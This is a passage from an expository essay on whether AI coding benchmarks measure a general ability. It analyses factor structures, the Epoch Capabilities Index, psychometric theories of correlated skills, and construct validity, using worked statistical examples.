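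The drop to 64% is the most striking figure, but it is also the least reliable because it comes from only four models. With that few, the first component would explain roughly 60% of the variance on average even if the four benchmarks were unrelated. In Krakauer's parallel analysis with seven models, the first component of shuffled scores reached 64% about one time in twenty. Krakauer accepts that four models can't confirm a second factor.

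The better evidence for a decline comes from the five benchmarks, where the share fell from 92% to 77% between the second and third periods. But each figure is based on only seven models. The average score meanwhile rose from 59% to 80%, so some benchmarks were closer to their ceilings. A narrower spread of models, or saturation, could lower the correlations even if models had not become more specialized.

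After the first component is subtracted from the 19 models' scores, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks are negative, and the average is −0.24. Krakauer interprets this as trade-offs between abilities and a further sign of specialization, but the subtraction itself produces negative correlations. It removes each model's overall level, so a model that is above that level on one benchmark must be below it on another. With five equally weighted benchmarks, the average would be about −1/4 even without trade-offs.

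The positive correlations that remain are more informative. HumanEval still correlates at 0.53 with GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. MATH, which contains competition problems, correlates at 0.59 with GPQA Diamond. So the short functions in HumanEval group with simple step-by-step arithmetic, and the harder mathematics groups with the science questions. The set contains only one coding benchmark, so it can't show whether coding benchmarks would group with one another.

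### Studies that find more than one factor

*From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) tested 60 models on 44 language tasks and kept eight factors. These include everyday language understanding, reading long documents, specialist knowledge and graduate-level reasoning. None of the tasks that define the factors requires writing code.

Eight factors can be compatible with a general factor, because different sets of factors can produce the same correlations. Suppose two coding benchmarks each load 0.7 on a general factor and 0.5 on a second factor, while two mathematics benchmarks each load 0.7 and −0.5 on the same factors. Benchmarks in the same subject then correlate at 0.7² + 0.5² = 0.74, and benchmarks in different subjects correlate at 0.7² − 0.5² = 0.24. Uncorrelated coding and mathematics factors produce the same correlations if each benchmark loads 0.85 on its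 own subject's factor and 0.14 on the other.

Switching between such descriptions is called rotation. Common rotation methods favour solutions in which each factor has high loadings on only a few tasks, because those factors are easier to name. These methods tend to divide a general factor among several narrower ones, so finding several named skills in a rotated solution is weak evidence against a general factor.

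Maimon and colleagues compared their factors with Chatbot Arena ratings for the 13 models that appeared in both datasets. The average of a model's eight factor scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 with its Arena rating. The correlation was 0.28 for the equivalent average from principal component analysis and about 0.86 for a plain average of the task scores. The factors may help describe a model's strengths, but in this comparison they were no better than a plain average for ranking models overall.

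In confirmatory factor analysis, researchers specify several possible structures in advance and test which fits the data best. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to over 4,000 entries from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of freely available models. The leaderboard's six benchmarks cover mathematics, knowledge, reasoning and following instructions, but not coding.

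The researchers compared six structures using answers to individual questions. In the table, misfit is the error in reproducing the correlations between questions, so lower is better. Prediction is the chance that the structure gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher probability of being correct than a randomly chosen wrong one, measured on answers left out of the fitting.

| Structure | Misfit | Prediction |
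|---|---|---|
| Six unrelated benchmark factors | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general factor only | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| A general factor that acts through six benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Six correlated benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| A general factor plus six unrelated benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| A general factor plus six correlated benchmark factors | 0.04 | 0.77 |

Hardy and colleagues prefer the fifth structure, which has low misfit and predicts new answers well. The sixth reproduces the correlations slightly better but predicts new answers much worse, which suggests overfitting. A general factor alone does worse on both measures than a general factor with separate benchmark factors. So a model's score on one of these benchmarks reflects both its general level and something specific to that benchmark.

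The second part affects the top of the ranking. When the researchers ranked models by the general factor alone, the new order correlated with the leaderboard at a rho of 0.86. About 90% of the models in the leaderboard's top 1% stayed in the top 10%, but only one stayed in the top 1%.

### Why the number of factors differs

A wide spread of models enlarges the first component, just as it raises a single correlation. Near-duplicate models also distort it. Many entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard are modified copies or combinations of a few base models, so a quirk of one base model can appear hundreds of times and be mistaken for a factor. Hardy and colleagues allowed for this in part of their analysis by modelling who submitted each entry.

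The choice of benchmarks limits which factors can appear. A coding factor requires several coding benchmarks that correlate more strongly with one another than with the other benchmarks. Adding a single benchmark can also change the result. When Krakauer added MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, only nine models had all six scores. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to about 62%, and HumanEval's weight fell from 0.45 to 0.20. These changes could come from the new benchmark or from the loss of ten models.

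Researchers can handle missing scores in two ways, both imperfect. Krakauer kept only models with complete results, which left very few recent ones because companies stop reporting scores on older benchmarks. Epoch AI kept models with at least eight scores and estimated each missing score from the five most similar models. Estimated scores follow patterns already in the data, so they can make models look more alike than they are. For example, if the models most similar to a Claude model are other Claude models, this method could exaggerate the Claudiness component.

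The number of factors found also depends on the rule for counting them. Maimon and colleagues kept factors with a variance above 1, roughly the variance of a single standardized task, and also required the factors together to reach 85% of the total variance. These rules are looser than parallel analysis, which can miss a second factor when the first is very large. The variances of all components must add up to the number of benchmarks. In Krakauer's main analysis, the first component had a variance of 4.50 out of 5, which left 0.50 for all the others. The threshold for a second component was 1.48, so none could have passed, whatever the models' real abilities. The same was true in six of Krakauer's seven parallel analyses.

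DevBench's two or three components, from nine models and six kinds of code completion, involve the same difficulties on a smaller scale.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index assumes a single general ability from the start and uses it to compare models that have taken different benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. It gives each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope α, and assumes that

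$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(C-D)}}$$

This is the logistic curve used earlier to explain saturation, with an added slope. A larger slope makes scores rise more steeply around the benchmark's difficulty. A computer program then finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best match all the known scores.

If a model scores 90% on an easy benchmark and 20% on a hard one, the difference helps to show how much harder the second is. With scores from models tested on both, researchers can put a weak model tested only on easy benchmarks on the same scale as a strong one tested only on hard ones. Ho and colleagues fitted such a scale to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations.

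The index's units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI now sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. When the index launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. Epoch AI now requires a model to have scores on at least four benchmarks.

Ho and colleagues use one number for each model's capability. They acknowledge that it can't fully describe a model, but they wanted to see whether the simplest version would work. For benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the fitted curve accounts for 71% of the variation on average. Capability also accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithms of METR's time horizons. SWE-bench Verified scores alone predicted those time horizons worse than guessing the average did, although few models had both figures.

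Some benchmark scores differ from what a model's single fitted capability number predicts. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which tests whether a model can work out where a photograph was taken, Gemini models scored higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower.

Epoch AI also calculates separate indexes for software engineering and mathematics, described in *Domain-specific ECI*. A mathematics index of 160 means a model does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a typical model with a general index of 160. If the model's general index is only 155, mathematics is a relative strength. The method rescales each subject to match the general index, so the indexes can't show whether models as a group are improving faster at coding or mathematics.

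According to Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), most generations of Claude models have a higher software engineering index than general index. Their mathematics index has been lower than the general index, but for Opus 4.6 and 4.7 the two are within a point of each other. This pattern matches the Claudiness component and the errors on SWE-bench Verified, but the three results aren't independent because they all come from Epoch AI's collection of scores.

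### Four axes instead of one

A 2026 alternative to the index scores each model on four abilities. It also includes groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts. A single scale can't describe both people and models well, because most people do almost perfectly on simple visual puzzles and close to chance on graduate science questions, while many models do the opposite.

Each benchmark has a separate loading for each ability. The method multiplies each of a model's abilities by its loading, adds the products, subtracts the benchmark's difficulty and converts the result to a score with a logistic curve. Strength in one ability can therefore make up for weakness in another.

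Each of the four abilities gets its name from the benchmarks that depend most purely on it. The abilities are fluid intelligence (abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and "legacy QA" (mainly older question-answering benchmarks). None of the four is specific to coding. SWE-Bench Pro helps define the agentic ability, along with other benchmarks in which a model works through a long task.

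The four-axis version predicts held-out scores much better than a one-axis version fitted to the same data. But those data include the human groups, whose pattern of strengths one axis can't reproduce, so the improvement doesn't show that four abilities are needed to describe models alone.

The axes also depend on assumptions. Only 6% of the possible scores are available, and without further information, repeated runs of the program produced two different sets of axes. The runs produced a single set only after the method included the assumptions that experts are at least as good as non-experts at everything and that each new model in a family is probably better than the last. The legacy axis may partly reflect when companies tested their models, because no leading model has a score on the benchmarks that define that axis most clearly.

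## Why scores rise together

A general factor summarises how closely scores move together, but several quite different causes could produce one. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, compare two things it might resemble, temperature and an economic index. Readings from a set of mediocre thermometers correlate because the temperature causes all of them, whereas an economic index summarises many related figures without making any company succeed or fail. If the general factor in coding scores is like temperature, a developer who raises it improves every score, but if it is like an economic index, a developer can only work on the separate skills it summarises.

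### One ability or a common cause

The simplest explanation is that all the tasks depend on one underlying ability, and models differ in how much of it they have. The strict form of this explanation implies that two models with equal ability score differently on a benchmark only because of luck or something peculiar to that benchmark. Epoch AI's Claude-related component departs slightly from this, because it affects several benchmarks at once. A looser form allows a few narrower abilities alongside the general one. Both forms leave open what the general ability is, and van der Maas and colleagues make the same complaint about human intelligence. After a century of research, psychologists still don't agree on where *g* comes from.

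A common cause can produce the same correlations without any shared ability. Among children, shoe size and vocabulary correlate because both grow with age. If shoe size correlates with age at 0.9, vocabulary with age at 0.8, and nothing else connects them, they correlate with each other at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Adding height and arithmetic to the data would give a strong general factor, and that factor would mostly be age. Among children of exactly the same age, the correlation between shoe size and vocabulary would disappear.

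For language models, the counterpart of age could be release date, training compute (the amount of calculation used in training) or size, usually measured by the number of parameters (the internal values that training adjusts). Krakauer found that release date accounted for 47% to 72% of the variation in scores on each of five benchmarks. With that trend subtracted, the average correlation between benchmarks was still 0.71, and HumanEval and GSM8K correlated at 0.90.

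Krakauer gives the average correlation before this correction as 0.82, but that is also the average for the larger set of eight benchmarks. For these five, the first component's 90% share implies an average of about 0.87. Release date therefore probably explains more of the agreement than the fall from 0.82 to 0.71 suggests, but far from all of it. Subtracting the trend over time also leaves much of the effect of model size in place, because companies often release a large and a small model at about the same time.

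### Model size and nineteen reasoning tasks

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) examined model size directly, using 4,395 models from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. The scores come from 19 multiple-choice reasoning tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, such as detecting sarcasm and keeping track of objects as people swap them. None of the tasks involves writing code.

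The average rank correlation between two tasks was 0.64. The highest was 0.93, between two tasks that require recalling details from a list. The lowest was 0.11, between a task about sports and a puzzle about who is lying.

For each task, Kearns fitted a curve that predicts a model's score from its number of parameters, *n*:

$$\text{expected score} = c + \frac{1-c}{1+e^{-\alpha(\ln n-\beta)}}$$

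Here *c* is the score from guessing, which is 0.5 for a question with two options. β sets how large a model must be to do well, and α sets how quickly scores rise around that size. Model size explained as little as 12% of the variation in scores on the puzzle about lying and as much as 52% on a task about humorous misspellings of names.

Kearns then subtracted the predicted scores and correlated what was left. The average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and a few correlations became slightly negative. The variance of the first component fell from 11.70 to 9.34, out of a possible 19. So about three quarters of the average correlation remained after the adjustment for size.

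Size explains too little of the variation in scores to be the only reason they rise together. If it were the only reason, even two tasks that depended on size as much as the misspelling task does would correlate at no more than about 0.52, which is below the average correlation.

Kearns proposes a model in which size affects abilities and abilities affect scores. For ability *k* and task *i*,

$$\text{ability}_k = w_k \ln n + e_k, \qquad \text{score}_i = \sum_k \lambda_{ik}\,\text{ability}_k + u_i$$

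The weight *w* measures how strongly an ability grows with size, and *e* allows two models of the same size to differ in ability. λ and *u* mean the same as in ordinary factor analysis. Kearns first converts the scores to a scale that removes the effect of guessing and undoes the flattening near the ceiling.

Ordinary factor analysis of the raw scores produced one dominant factor with 72% of the shared variation. In Kearns's model, which used converted scores and included size, the three largest factors had 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was a stand-in for size and that there is no need for a general ability. But when Kearns analysed the converted scores without size, the three largest factors had 41%, 37% and 14%, so converting the scores split the dominant factor and adding size hardly changed the result. The split isn't strong evidence against a general ability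 either, because a rotated solution can divide a general ability among several factors.

A prediction test gives clearer evidence that the number of parameters captures only part of what the tasks have in common. Kearns withheld one task at a time and estimated each model's abilities from the other 18. Kearns then used the lowest 80% of scores on the withheld task to work out how those abilities related to it, and predicted the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.16 with Kearns's statistical model, 1.47 with principal components and 3.56 with the number of parameters alone. The difference between the first two isn't statistically significant (p = 0.64), and a single task accounts for about 70% of it. But the number of parameters alone did worse than Kearns's model on all 19 tasks.

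Training quality could account for much of the remaining 0.48. Two models with seven billion parameters count as equally large even if one was trained on far more text, or on better text. If more or better text raises all of a model's scores, it adds to the 0.48 just as a general ability would. Subtracting size can also remove part of the ability it was meant to isolate, if larger models have more of that ability.

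Outsiders can't repeat the analysis on the leading coding models because the developers rarely publish parameter counts. Krakauer found them for only 13 of 39 models. Kearns cautions that the study only observes existing models, so it can't establish what causes their scores.

### A deep world and a contingent world

Developers may also produce a general factor by working on many unrelated skills at once. The Epoch AI essay that introduced Claudiness presents this possibility as a thought experiment about two worlds.

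In the "deep" world, one ability determines how well a model does on tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only raise that one ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and each takes completely different work to improve. Developers do all of that work because customers want models that can do many things.

Both worlds can produce almost the same table of scores. In the earlier formula for the effect of spread, the shared part of a model's scores would be its ability in the deep world, but in the contingent world it could be the amount of work its developer put into every skill. As long as the shared part varies by the same amount in both worlds, the correlation is the same. The worlds differ in what would happen if a developer worked only on coding.

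AI has at times resembled each world. DeepMind's AlphaGo was better than any human at Go but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned to predict the next word in ordinary web text and then beat specialised systems at many language tasks.

The essay treats Claudiness as a bit of evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding, and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. If the work on coding had raised one general ability, the models should have improved at mathematics too. The essay suggests that some improvement does carry over between tasks, and that Claudiness may show where this stops.

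The author also says this isn't very strong evidence, because the component is only borderline significant and a mostly deep world with a little specialisation would produce it too. Stronger evidence might come from how much developers spend on specialised training data, such as practice environments for particular industries. But that spending could also occur in a deep world if training on one industry's tasks helped with the others.

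The essay proposes testing models on something unusual that they can't have seen in training, and checking whether the scores follow the general factor, as they should in the deep world. This is difficult because outsiders don't know what the training data contained, so they can't tell what is unusual for a model. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also tend to attract attention, which could make exceptions look more common than they are.

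The test in four esoteric programming languages is close to what the author has in mind. The six agents ranked much as they did on Terminal-Bench. That result fits a deep world, but it fits equally well if the companies with the best agents had trained them thoroughly in running commands and learning from the results, since those skills would still apply in an unfamiliar language.

Forecasts depend on why scores rise together. If the reason is that developers work on many separate skills, scores can still rise on every benchmark, but only while developers have the resources to work on each skill. Models would improve little on tasks they hadn't been trained for.

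### Tasks that share small skills

In *A Hierarchy without a General Factor* (1916), the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that a general factor can appear even when nothing is common to all the tests. He was answering Spearman, who believed that general ability was proved to exist if any two columns of the correlation table were proportional, apart from noise. A single factor produces this pattern when it accounts for all the correlations.

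Thomson used dice to represent small skills. An imaginary pupil's mark on a test was the total shown by a particular set of dice, and some dice counted toward more than one test. The expected correlation between two tests is

$$r = \frac{\text{dice in both tests}}{\sqrt{\text{dice in the first} \times \text{dice in the second}}}$$

One of the tests used 20 dice and another used 21, with five in common, so their correlation was 5/√420, or 0.24. Of the 145 dice used across all ten tests, 109 counted toward only one test each and 36 counted toward several, but never more than five.

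The resulting correlations differed by an average of only 0.016 from those of a second design, in which 19 dice counted toward every test. Thomson estimated that it would take more than a thousand pupils to tell the two sets apart. He and his students then threw the dice for 36 imaginary pupils, 5,220 dice in all, and the results passed Spearman's test for a general factor.

Thomson chose which tests would share which dice, and he admitted that the arrangement wasn't random. He argued that Spearman's test couldn't distinguish scores produced this way from scores produced by a general ability. He also warned against concluding that general ability is a fiction, because the mathematics didn't settle whether it exists.

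Coding tasks could overlap in this way. To repair the Django login function, a model must understand a written report, search a project, read Python and predict the effect of an edit. A contest problem also requires reading a description and knowing Python, but it doesn't require searching a project and may need an algorithm that the repair doesn't. If two benchmarks each depended equally on 25 small skills and shared 20 of them, their scores would correlate at 0.80 even if the skills were unrelated to one another.

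The theory predicts that tasks with more skills in common correlate more strongly. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, list three objections that the psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck raised:

- Some very narrow tests have high loadings on the general factor, although they should draw on few skills.
- Some tests that seem unrelated correlate strongly, while repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards correlate only modestly.
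- Brain damage can impair one specific ability, although the loss of shared skills should affect many.

The 2017 paper by van der Maas and colleagues is less sure that the findings behind these objections are robust.

Coding benchmarks show something like the second pattern. In the analysis of 156 models, LiveCodeBench's loadings are closer to those of a set of science questions than to those of Terminal-Bench. Overlap could still explain this if LiveCodeBench shares more skills with the science questions than with Terminal-Bench. It may, since contest problems and hard science questions both require long reasoning from a short text. But if researchers infer the overlap from the correlations, the theory can explain any result. To test it fairly, they would have to identify the small skills in advance.

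### Skills that help one another grow

In 2006, van der Maas and colleagues proposed that separate abilities may become correlated because each helps the others develop. For example, a better memory can help someone learn better strategies, which in turn make memory more efficient. They compare this to a lake, whose parts also affect one another. If lakes with clean water also tend to have more plants and more kinds of animals, factor analysis would find a general factor of lake quality, but biologists wouldn't need to look for a single substance behind it.

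Their model adapts equations that biologists use for populations of animals. The growth of ability *x* is

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = a_i x_i\left(1-\frac{x_i}{K_i}\right) + \frac{a_i x_i}{K_i}\sum_{j\neq i} M_{ij}\,x_j$$

The first term describes growth that slows as the ability approaches its own limit, *K*, and *a* sets the speed. The second term adds the help from other abilities, and *M* says how much ability *j* helps ability *i*. Growth stops when

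$$x_i = K_i + \sum_{j\neq i} M_{ij}\,x_j$$

so each ability ends at its own limit plus a contribution from all the others.

In the main simulation, 1,000 people each have 16 abilities. Their limits are unrelated and average 3, and every *M* is 0.05. An average ability then grows to 12, because 3 + 15 × 0.05 × 12 = 12. Each final ability is proportional to its own limit plus a fifth of the sum of all 16 limits. All of a person's abilities share that sum, so any two correlate at 1.04/2.04, or 0.51.

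The researchers also simulated people whose abilities don't help one another but whose limits correlate at 0.5, as they would if a single cause affected every limit. The correlations between abilities were again about 0.5, and a single factor fitted the data from both simulations well. In the first simulation, though, two people could reach the same general level for different reasons, such as a high limit on memory for one and on language for the other.

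A language model's skills could similarly reinforce each other during training. For instance, a model that reads English well may learn more from software documentation, and what it learns about software may help it understand technical English. Correlations across finished models wouldn't reveal this, because they reflect only each model's abilities at the end of training.

### What correlations leave open

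If all abilities help one another equally, the mutual-help model implies the same correlations as a single factor with equal loadings, so testing more language models could not separate the two. But other versions of the mutual-help model, such as one in which each ability helps only its neighbours in a circle, have no equivalent factor model. So correlations can rule out particular versions of an explanation without showing which kind of explanation is right.

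Kruis and Maris (2016), in *Three representations of the Ising model*, prove a similar result for data with two possible values, such as pass and fail. The same associations can come from a common cause, from mutual influence or from selection. Selection creates an association if cases are more likely to enter the data when their values agree. For instance, if a dataset mostly included models that were good at everything or bad at everything, two skills would be strongly correlated in it even if they were unrelated among all models.

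Kievit, Lindenberger and colleagues tested 785 people aged 14 to 24, and tested 566 of them again about a year and a half later (*Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence*, 2017). People who started out better at either vocabulary or reasoning improved more in the other. A model with these mutual effects fitted the data better than one with a single general ability. Kievit, Hofman and Nation (2019) replicated the result with 227 children aged 6 to 8.

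Researchers could do the same with checkpoints, the versions of a model that developers save during training. Across many training runs, they could check whether an early lead in one coding skill predicts faster improvement in another. Even if it does, better training data could cause both the lead and the improvement.

To rule that out, researchers would have to change one thing and hold the rest constant. The table shows what the strict form of each explanation predicts for two such changes.

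| Explanation | Extra training in one skill | A larger model with the same training data |
|---|---|---|
| One ability | If that skill improves, the others do too | If one score rises, all do |
| Size as a common cause of separate skills | Only that skill improves | All scores rise |
| Separate skills that developers improve together | Only that skill improves | Little changes |
| Overlapping small skills | Scores rise on tasks that use what the model learned | Depends on which small skills improve |
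| Skills that strengthen one another | Other skills improve faster in later training | Depends on which limits rise |

Researchers could test both changes in one experiment by training models from scratch at several sizes, with several amounts of code at each size and the other text held constant. Size, data and effort tend to increase together in released models, which makes their effects hard to separate, but the experiment would vary them independently. It would be expensive, and results from small models might not hold for large ones.

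More than one of these explanations can be true. Van der Maas and colleagues suggest that a general ability, overlap and mutual help may all play a part in human intelligence. The small CWM model's gains in predicting program output didn't carry over to repairing software. This is a counterexample to the strictest form of the one-ability explanation, but it doesn't show which of the others is right.

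Kearns suggests instead altering the parts of the network that a skill depends on. This would let researchers deliberately test a version of the brain-damage objection. Disabling whatever a model uses to keep track of a variable's value would lower scores on every coding task if coding depends on a single ability, but only on tasks that require tracking variables if it depends on overlapping skills.

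## What a correlation can show about what a benchmark measures

Correlations can't settle whether coding scores rise together because of one ability, many overlapping skills or a common cause. People who cite a score usually want to know only whether a high score on, say, SWE-bench Verified means that a model is good at coding. Psychologists treat this as a question of construct validity, and they have argued since the 1950s about how far correlations can answer it.

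### Three accounts of validity

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defines a construct as an attribute that researchers suppose people have and that shows in their test performance, such as proneness to anxiety. Some tests don't need a construct. For example, an employer who gives applicants a block puzzle cares only whether the scores predict something useful, not how well applicants handle blocks. Construct validity matters when people interpret a test as a measure of an attribute that no single outcome or set of tasks fully defines. Coding ability is such an attribute, since neither winning contests nor repairing software covers all of it.

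In their main example, scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. That figure shows how well the test predicts sweating, with no interpretation needed. Someone might say the test measures anxiety, but it could instead measure something else, such as academic ambition. Suppose the test also correlates at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale and hardly at all with social class or career aims. The high correlation fits anxiety, and the near-zero ones are just as informative because they make ambition unlikely.

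Campbell and Fiske (1959) turned this reasoning into a procedure in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. Different methods of measuring the same attribute should give results that agree (convergent validation), and measures of different attributes should agree less (discriminant validation). The methods have to differ substantially, because agreement between two nearly identical tests shows only that they are reliable.

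*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) defines a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Because this definition doesn't involve correlations, researchers should study the process by which the attribute affects the scores. OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.2 could reproduce the official fix for Django's login function is evidence about that process, because a model that remembers the fix can pass without any skill at repairing code.

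### From correlated scores to coding ability

The case for trusting a single coding benchmark often rests on an argument like this:

1. Coding benchmarks correlate highly with one another.
2. Tests that correlate highly measure the same thing.
3. What coding benchmarks measure is coding ability.
4. Therefore, any one coding benchmark measures coding ability.

How highly coding benchmarks correlate depends on which models are compared. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, but Terminal-Bench and TerminalWorld correlated at only 0.20 across eight leading models. Noise and a narrow spread of models often explain such low figures, but even 0.79 is too low to meet Cronbach and Meehl's standard. They let one test stand in for another only if almost none of the reliable variation in either is independent of the other. If two benchmarks each have a reliability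 of 0.95, an observed correlation of 0.79 implies a true correlation of 0.79/0.95, or about 0.83. Squaring that gives 0.69, so about 31% of the reliable variation in each benchmark has no linear relation to the other.

Nor does validity pass easily from one test to another. Suppose benchmark A correlates with benchmark B at 0.8, and B correlates at 0.7 with the quality of a model's work, Q. The correlation between A and Q can then lie anywhere in the range

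$$r_{AB}\,r_{BQ} \pm \sqrt{(1-r_{AB}^2)(1-r_{BQ}^2)} = 0.56 \pm 0.43$$

which runs from 0.13 to 0.99. Researchers therefore can't validate a new benchmark just by showing that it correlates with an established one.

### Height and weight

Two tests can correlate highly without measuring the same thing. Taller adults tend to be heavier, but a scale measures only weight. A diet can change a person's weight without changing their height.

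This example also shows a problem with the causal definition. Tall people are heavier partly because they are tall, so differences in height cause differences in the scale's readings. Taken literally, the definition would make the scale a valid test of height, even though the scale responds to mass from any source, not only from height. Similarly, coding ability surely affects scores on SWE-bench Verified, but so do memory of the projects and the quality of the scaffold. Since it is easy to show that ability has some effect on a score, it is more useful to find out how much other factors affect it.

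The rule is more plausible if it covers only tests that differ in many ways. SWE-bench Verified, LiveCodeBench and Terminal-Bench differ in task length, in the material they supply and in whether the model can run commands. Agreement among them is better evidence of a common cause than agreement between two sets of contest problems would be. But that cause could be model size, or the effort developers put into many separate skills, rather than an ability.

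Changing how a model is trained can help show whether two correlated benchmarks measure the same ability. Training a small CWM model on records of running programs raised its score on CRUXEval but didn't change its score on SWE-bench Verified. The training therefore improved something that CRUXEval measures and SWE-bench Verified doesn't, even if scores on the two benchmarks correlate closely across other models.

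### Coding ability or something broader

If coding benchmarks measure coding ability in particular, they should correlate more strongly with one another than with tests of mathematics or knowledge. The George Washington Social Intelligence Test, which was supposed to measure something different from general mental alertness, failed a check of this kind. Campbell and Fiske reproduce results from a 1936 study of the test by R. L. Thorndike. Three parts of the test (memory for names and faces, sense of humour, and recognising mental states) correlated with one another at 0.28 on average, but with three parts of a mental alertness test at 0.36.

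Coding benchmarks do only slightly better than that. Epoch AI's median correlation between benchmarks in different categories was still 0.68, and in one factor analysis LiveCodeBench was closer to a set of science questions than to Terminal-Bench.

Benchmarks outside coding show a similar lack of separation. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* took pairs of benchmarks and compared two ways of predicting whether a model would answer a question correctly. One used a single ability score per model for both benchmarks, and the other used a separate score for each benchmark. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, separate scores improved the predictions by only 0.011 when one benchmark tested reasoning and the other knowledge, and by 0.016 when both tested reasoning. These results therefore give no more reason to separate reasoning from knowledge than to separate one reasoning benchmark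 from another.

A benchmark's name can also be misleading. One question in BBQ, a test of social bias, states that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons carelessly. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy resembled rankings on reasoning benchmarks more than rankings on other bias benchmarks. Failure on a contest problem is similarly ambiguous, because it can result from weak programming or from not finding the right algorithm.

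The best reply is that a small margin between 0.79 and 0.68 may understate how distinct coding is. When models differ greatly in overall strength, that strength dominates every correlation. Suppose a benchmark's scores have a total variance of 100, of which 68 comes from general strength, 11 from something shared only within its subject, and 21 from the benchmark alone. Benchmarks in the same subject then correlate at 0.79 and benchmarks in different subjects at 0.68, as in Epoch AI's medians. Now take a set of models whose general strength varies half as widely. Its variance falls to a quarter, or 17, and the total falls to 49:

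| Models compared | Same subject | Different subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Wide range of general strength | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Half that range | 0.57 | 0.35 |

Both correlations fall, but the gap between them doubles from 0.11 to 0.22. A specific coding ability could therefore matter a good deal when comparing close competitors, even if it matters little when comparing all models. The calculation assumes that the subject-specific part varies as much in the narrower set as in the full one, which may not be true. Epoch AI's separate indexes give it some support, since most generations of Claude models do better at software engineering than their general level predicts.

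### When benchmarks share a way of marking

Two benchmarks can also correlate because they mark answers in the same way. Campbell and Fiske call every test a "trait-method unit" because each score reflects both the attribute and the procedure for measuring it. In a 1934 study they use as an example, schoolchildren rated one another on courtesy, honesty, poise and drive. Ratings of different traits correlated at 0.63 to 0.78, but ratings correlated with word-association test scores for the same trait at only 0.10 to 0.16. Correcting for the unreliability of the word-association test raises the lower correlations only to between 0.18 and 0.28. The ratings seem to have mostly reflected a general opinion of each classmate.

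Most coding benchmarks grade answers with unit tests. Some habits help a model on any benchmark of this kind, such as running a project's existing tests before submitting or guessing which function names the hidden tests will call. Other good habits, such as writing readable code, do not raise its score.

Suppose researchers measure two abilities, writing new code and repairing old code, and mark each in two ways, with unit tests and with a programmer's review. In this invented example, 40% of the variance in each score comes from the ability, 40% from the marking method and 20% from noise. The two abilities correlate at 0.30. The effects of the two marking methods are unrelated to each other and to the abilities. The expected correlations are:

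| | Writing, tests | Repair, tests | Writing, review | Repair, review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Writing, tests** | (0.80) | | | |
| **Repair, tests** | 0.52 | (0.80) | | |
| **Writing, review** | 0.40 | 0.12 | (0.80) | |
| **Repair, review** | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.52 | (0.80) |

The figures in brackets are reliabilities. Two scores for different abilities correlate at 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.12 if they are marked in different ways. If they are marked in the same way, the shared marking method adds the full 0.40 and the correlation rises to 0.52. That is higher than the 0.40 between two scores for the same ability marked in different ways. A researcher with only the test-marked scores would see only the 0.52 and could easily conclude that writing and repair are nearly the same skill.

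Averaging more benchmarks reduces noise, which supports Kearns's argument that many separate measurements of an ability should improve the estimate even though individual benchmarks have faults. But averaging doesn't remove a method effect that all the benchmarks share. In the example, averaging a large number of test-marked repair benchmarks would remove the 20% of the variance that is noise. The method effect would remain, so the share of the variance due to repair ability would rise from 40% to at most 50%.

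Two benchmarks may correlate partly because they share a question format. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* sorted benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusing harmful requests into three formats: multiple choice, free answers marked by exact match, and free answers marked by a language model. Sharing a format predicted a higher correlation between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as sharing a subject did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). The analysis doesn't control for differences in the models' general ability, and these benchmarks don't test code. A direct check for coding would compare the same models on the same tasks under two kinds of marking.

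### When an impure proxy is enough

A benchmark can still be useful for choosing a model. Like the employer with the block puzzle, a company that wants bugs fixed in a Python web framework can use SWE-bench Verified scores if models with higher scores have tended to do that work better. It doesn't need to know what mixture of skill, memory and familiarity with tests produced the scores. If scores and usefulness correlate at 0.80 and follow a bell curve, the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen models is the more useful one 80% of the time.

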